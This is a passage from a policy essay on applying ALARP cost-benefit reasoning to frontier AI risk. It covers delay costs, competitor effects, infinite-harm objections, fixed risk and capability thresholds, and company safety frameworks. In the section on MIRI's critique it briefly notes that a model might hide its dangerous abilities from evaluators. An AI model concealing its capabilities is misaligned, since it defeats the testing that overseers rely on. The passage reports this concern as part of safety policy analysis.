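Suppose a 90-day wait delays a company's next model by 90 days and costs it £10 million a day in profit that it never recovers, or £900 million in total. With the same values as before, ALARP requires the wait if it prevents at least 45 deaths on average, for example by cutting the chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by about 1 in 220. For a disaster that kills a million people, a cut of about 1 in 22,000 would be enough. A 60-day wait would cost £600 million and would need to prevent at least 30 deaths on average.

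The cost of waiting depends on what competitors do. If they keep working, the company may lose its customers for good. If the law makes everyone wait, most customers may simply buy later, and the company loses little more than the interest on its delayed income. At 3.5 percent a year, 90 days' interest on £900 million is about £8 million, so the wait would need to prevent only 0.4 deaths. A measure that is grossly disproportionate for one company can therefore be reasonable as a rule for the whole industry.

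Waiting lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time, for example to test the model or repair its safeguards. Waiting also delays the model's benefits to other people, such as new medicines, and ministers writing the law should take that into account.

#### When criminals can switch to a rival

Competitors' models also affect how much a safeguard achieves. Suppose the £10 million safeguard stops criminals from using one company's model, but nine in ten of them switch to an equally capable rival model. The safeguard then prevents 0.05 deaths a year instead of 0.5, and the most the company must spend on it falls to £1 million. If every developer makes the same calculation, none installs the safeguard, although together they could prevent most of the harm.

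An inspector could tell the developer not to count the criminals who switch to other models, just as a railway need not count the passengers who drive instead when fares rise. That would keep the limit at £10 million, but the first company to comply would spend a lot for little safety. It would be better for a regulator to require the safeguard from every developer it can reach, although criminals could still use models from developers abroad and open-weight models already in circulation.

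### Whether ALARP can handle a catastrophe

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They propose ALARP, which they think eases this problem because it allows a developer to go ahead once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they would bring.

If extinction counts as an infinite harm, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer can never refuse a precaution, including not building the model. Somebody has to give the harm a finite value before the developer can weigh a precaution's cost against it. Even counting only the 8 billion people now alive, halving a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction would prevent an average of 4,000 deaths a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, that justifies spending £80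 billion a year.

ALARP is more useful here as a disciplined way to consider precautions than as a formula, because many of the reasons for adopting or refusing a precaution do not depend on the probability of extinction. But it gives poor guidance on whether to build the model.

#### Fixed limits

Koessler and colleagues consider fixed risk thresholds, which set how likely a given harm may be before a developer must act or stop. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable. Measuring the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can also keep the company from guarding heavily against one while neglecting the other.

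Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which specify an ability, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, and the precautions a model with that ability needs. Evaluators can test for an ability much more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. However, an ability is only an approximate guide to risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

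Koessler and colleagues would use the two together. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then traces the ways a model could cause the harm, and then works out which abilities would take the risk over the limit without further safeguards. They would use the risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to settle them until the estimates become more reliable. They also describe other industries that require risk to be ALARP below a fixed upper limit. This combination suits AI better than either rule alone, because the limit deals with disasters that no spending could excuse, and ALARP deals with cheap precautions that a developer might skip while staying under the limit. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a more detailed fixed limit, a "risk budget" that caps the contribution of each component of an AI system.

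Very few companies have taken the first step of defining how much risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks stated a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining one. Some came close to specifying severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set a level of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for some kinds of misuse. Neither company stated the probability of such harm at which it would stop.

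California's law on frontier AI may discourage companies from making more precise safety commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a numerical one. A regulator could remove the incentive to be vague by setting the numerical limit itself.

#### Whether anyone can make the estimates

The most sceptical view comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that a list of foreseeable dangers cannot establish the total risk from a technology that nobody understands well. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, particularly if the model can hide what it can do.

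They nevertheless want developers to publish more numbers. They think a company should estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are and how much remaining risk it will accept, even if some of the figures are guesses. They expect honest estimates to show that building ever more powerful models is reckless. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none had a process for producing such probabilities.

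A developer that thinks the danger is small can reject the prediction and still agree to estimate the risk in numbers. If it puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million and an inspector puts it at 1 in 10,000, they can at least identify which step of the attack they disagree about and test it. But companies would have a strong incentive to guess low, and an official might then treat a published guess of 1 in a million as if it came from a century of accident records.

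Anthropic said the risk reports it introduced in February 2026 quantify risk across all its deployed models, which partly meets what Collman and colleagues asked for. Its policy still doesn't set a probability of catastrophe above which the company would have to stop.
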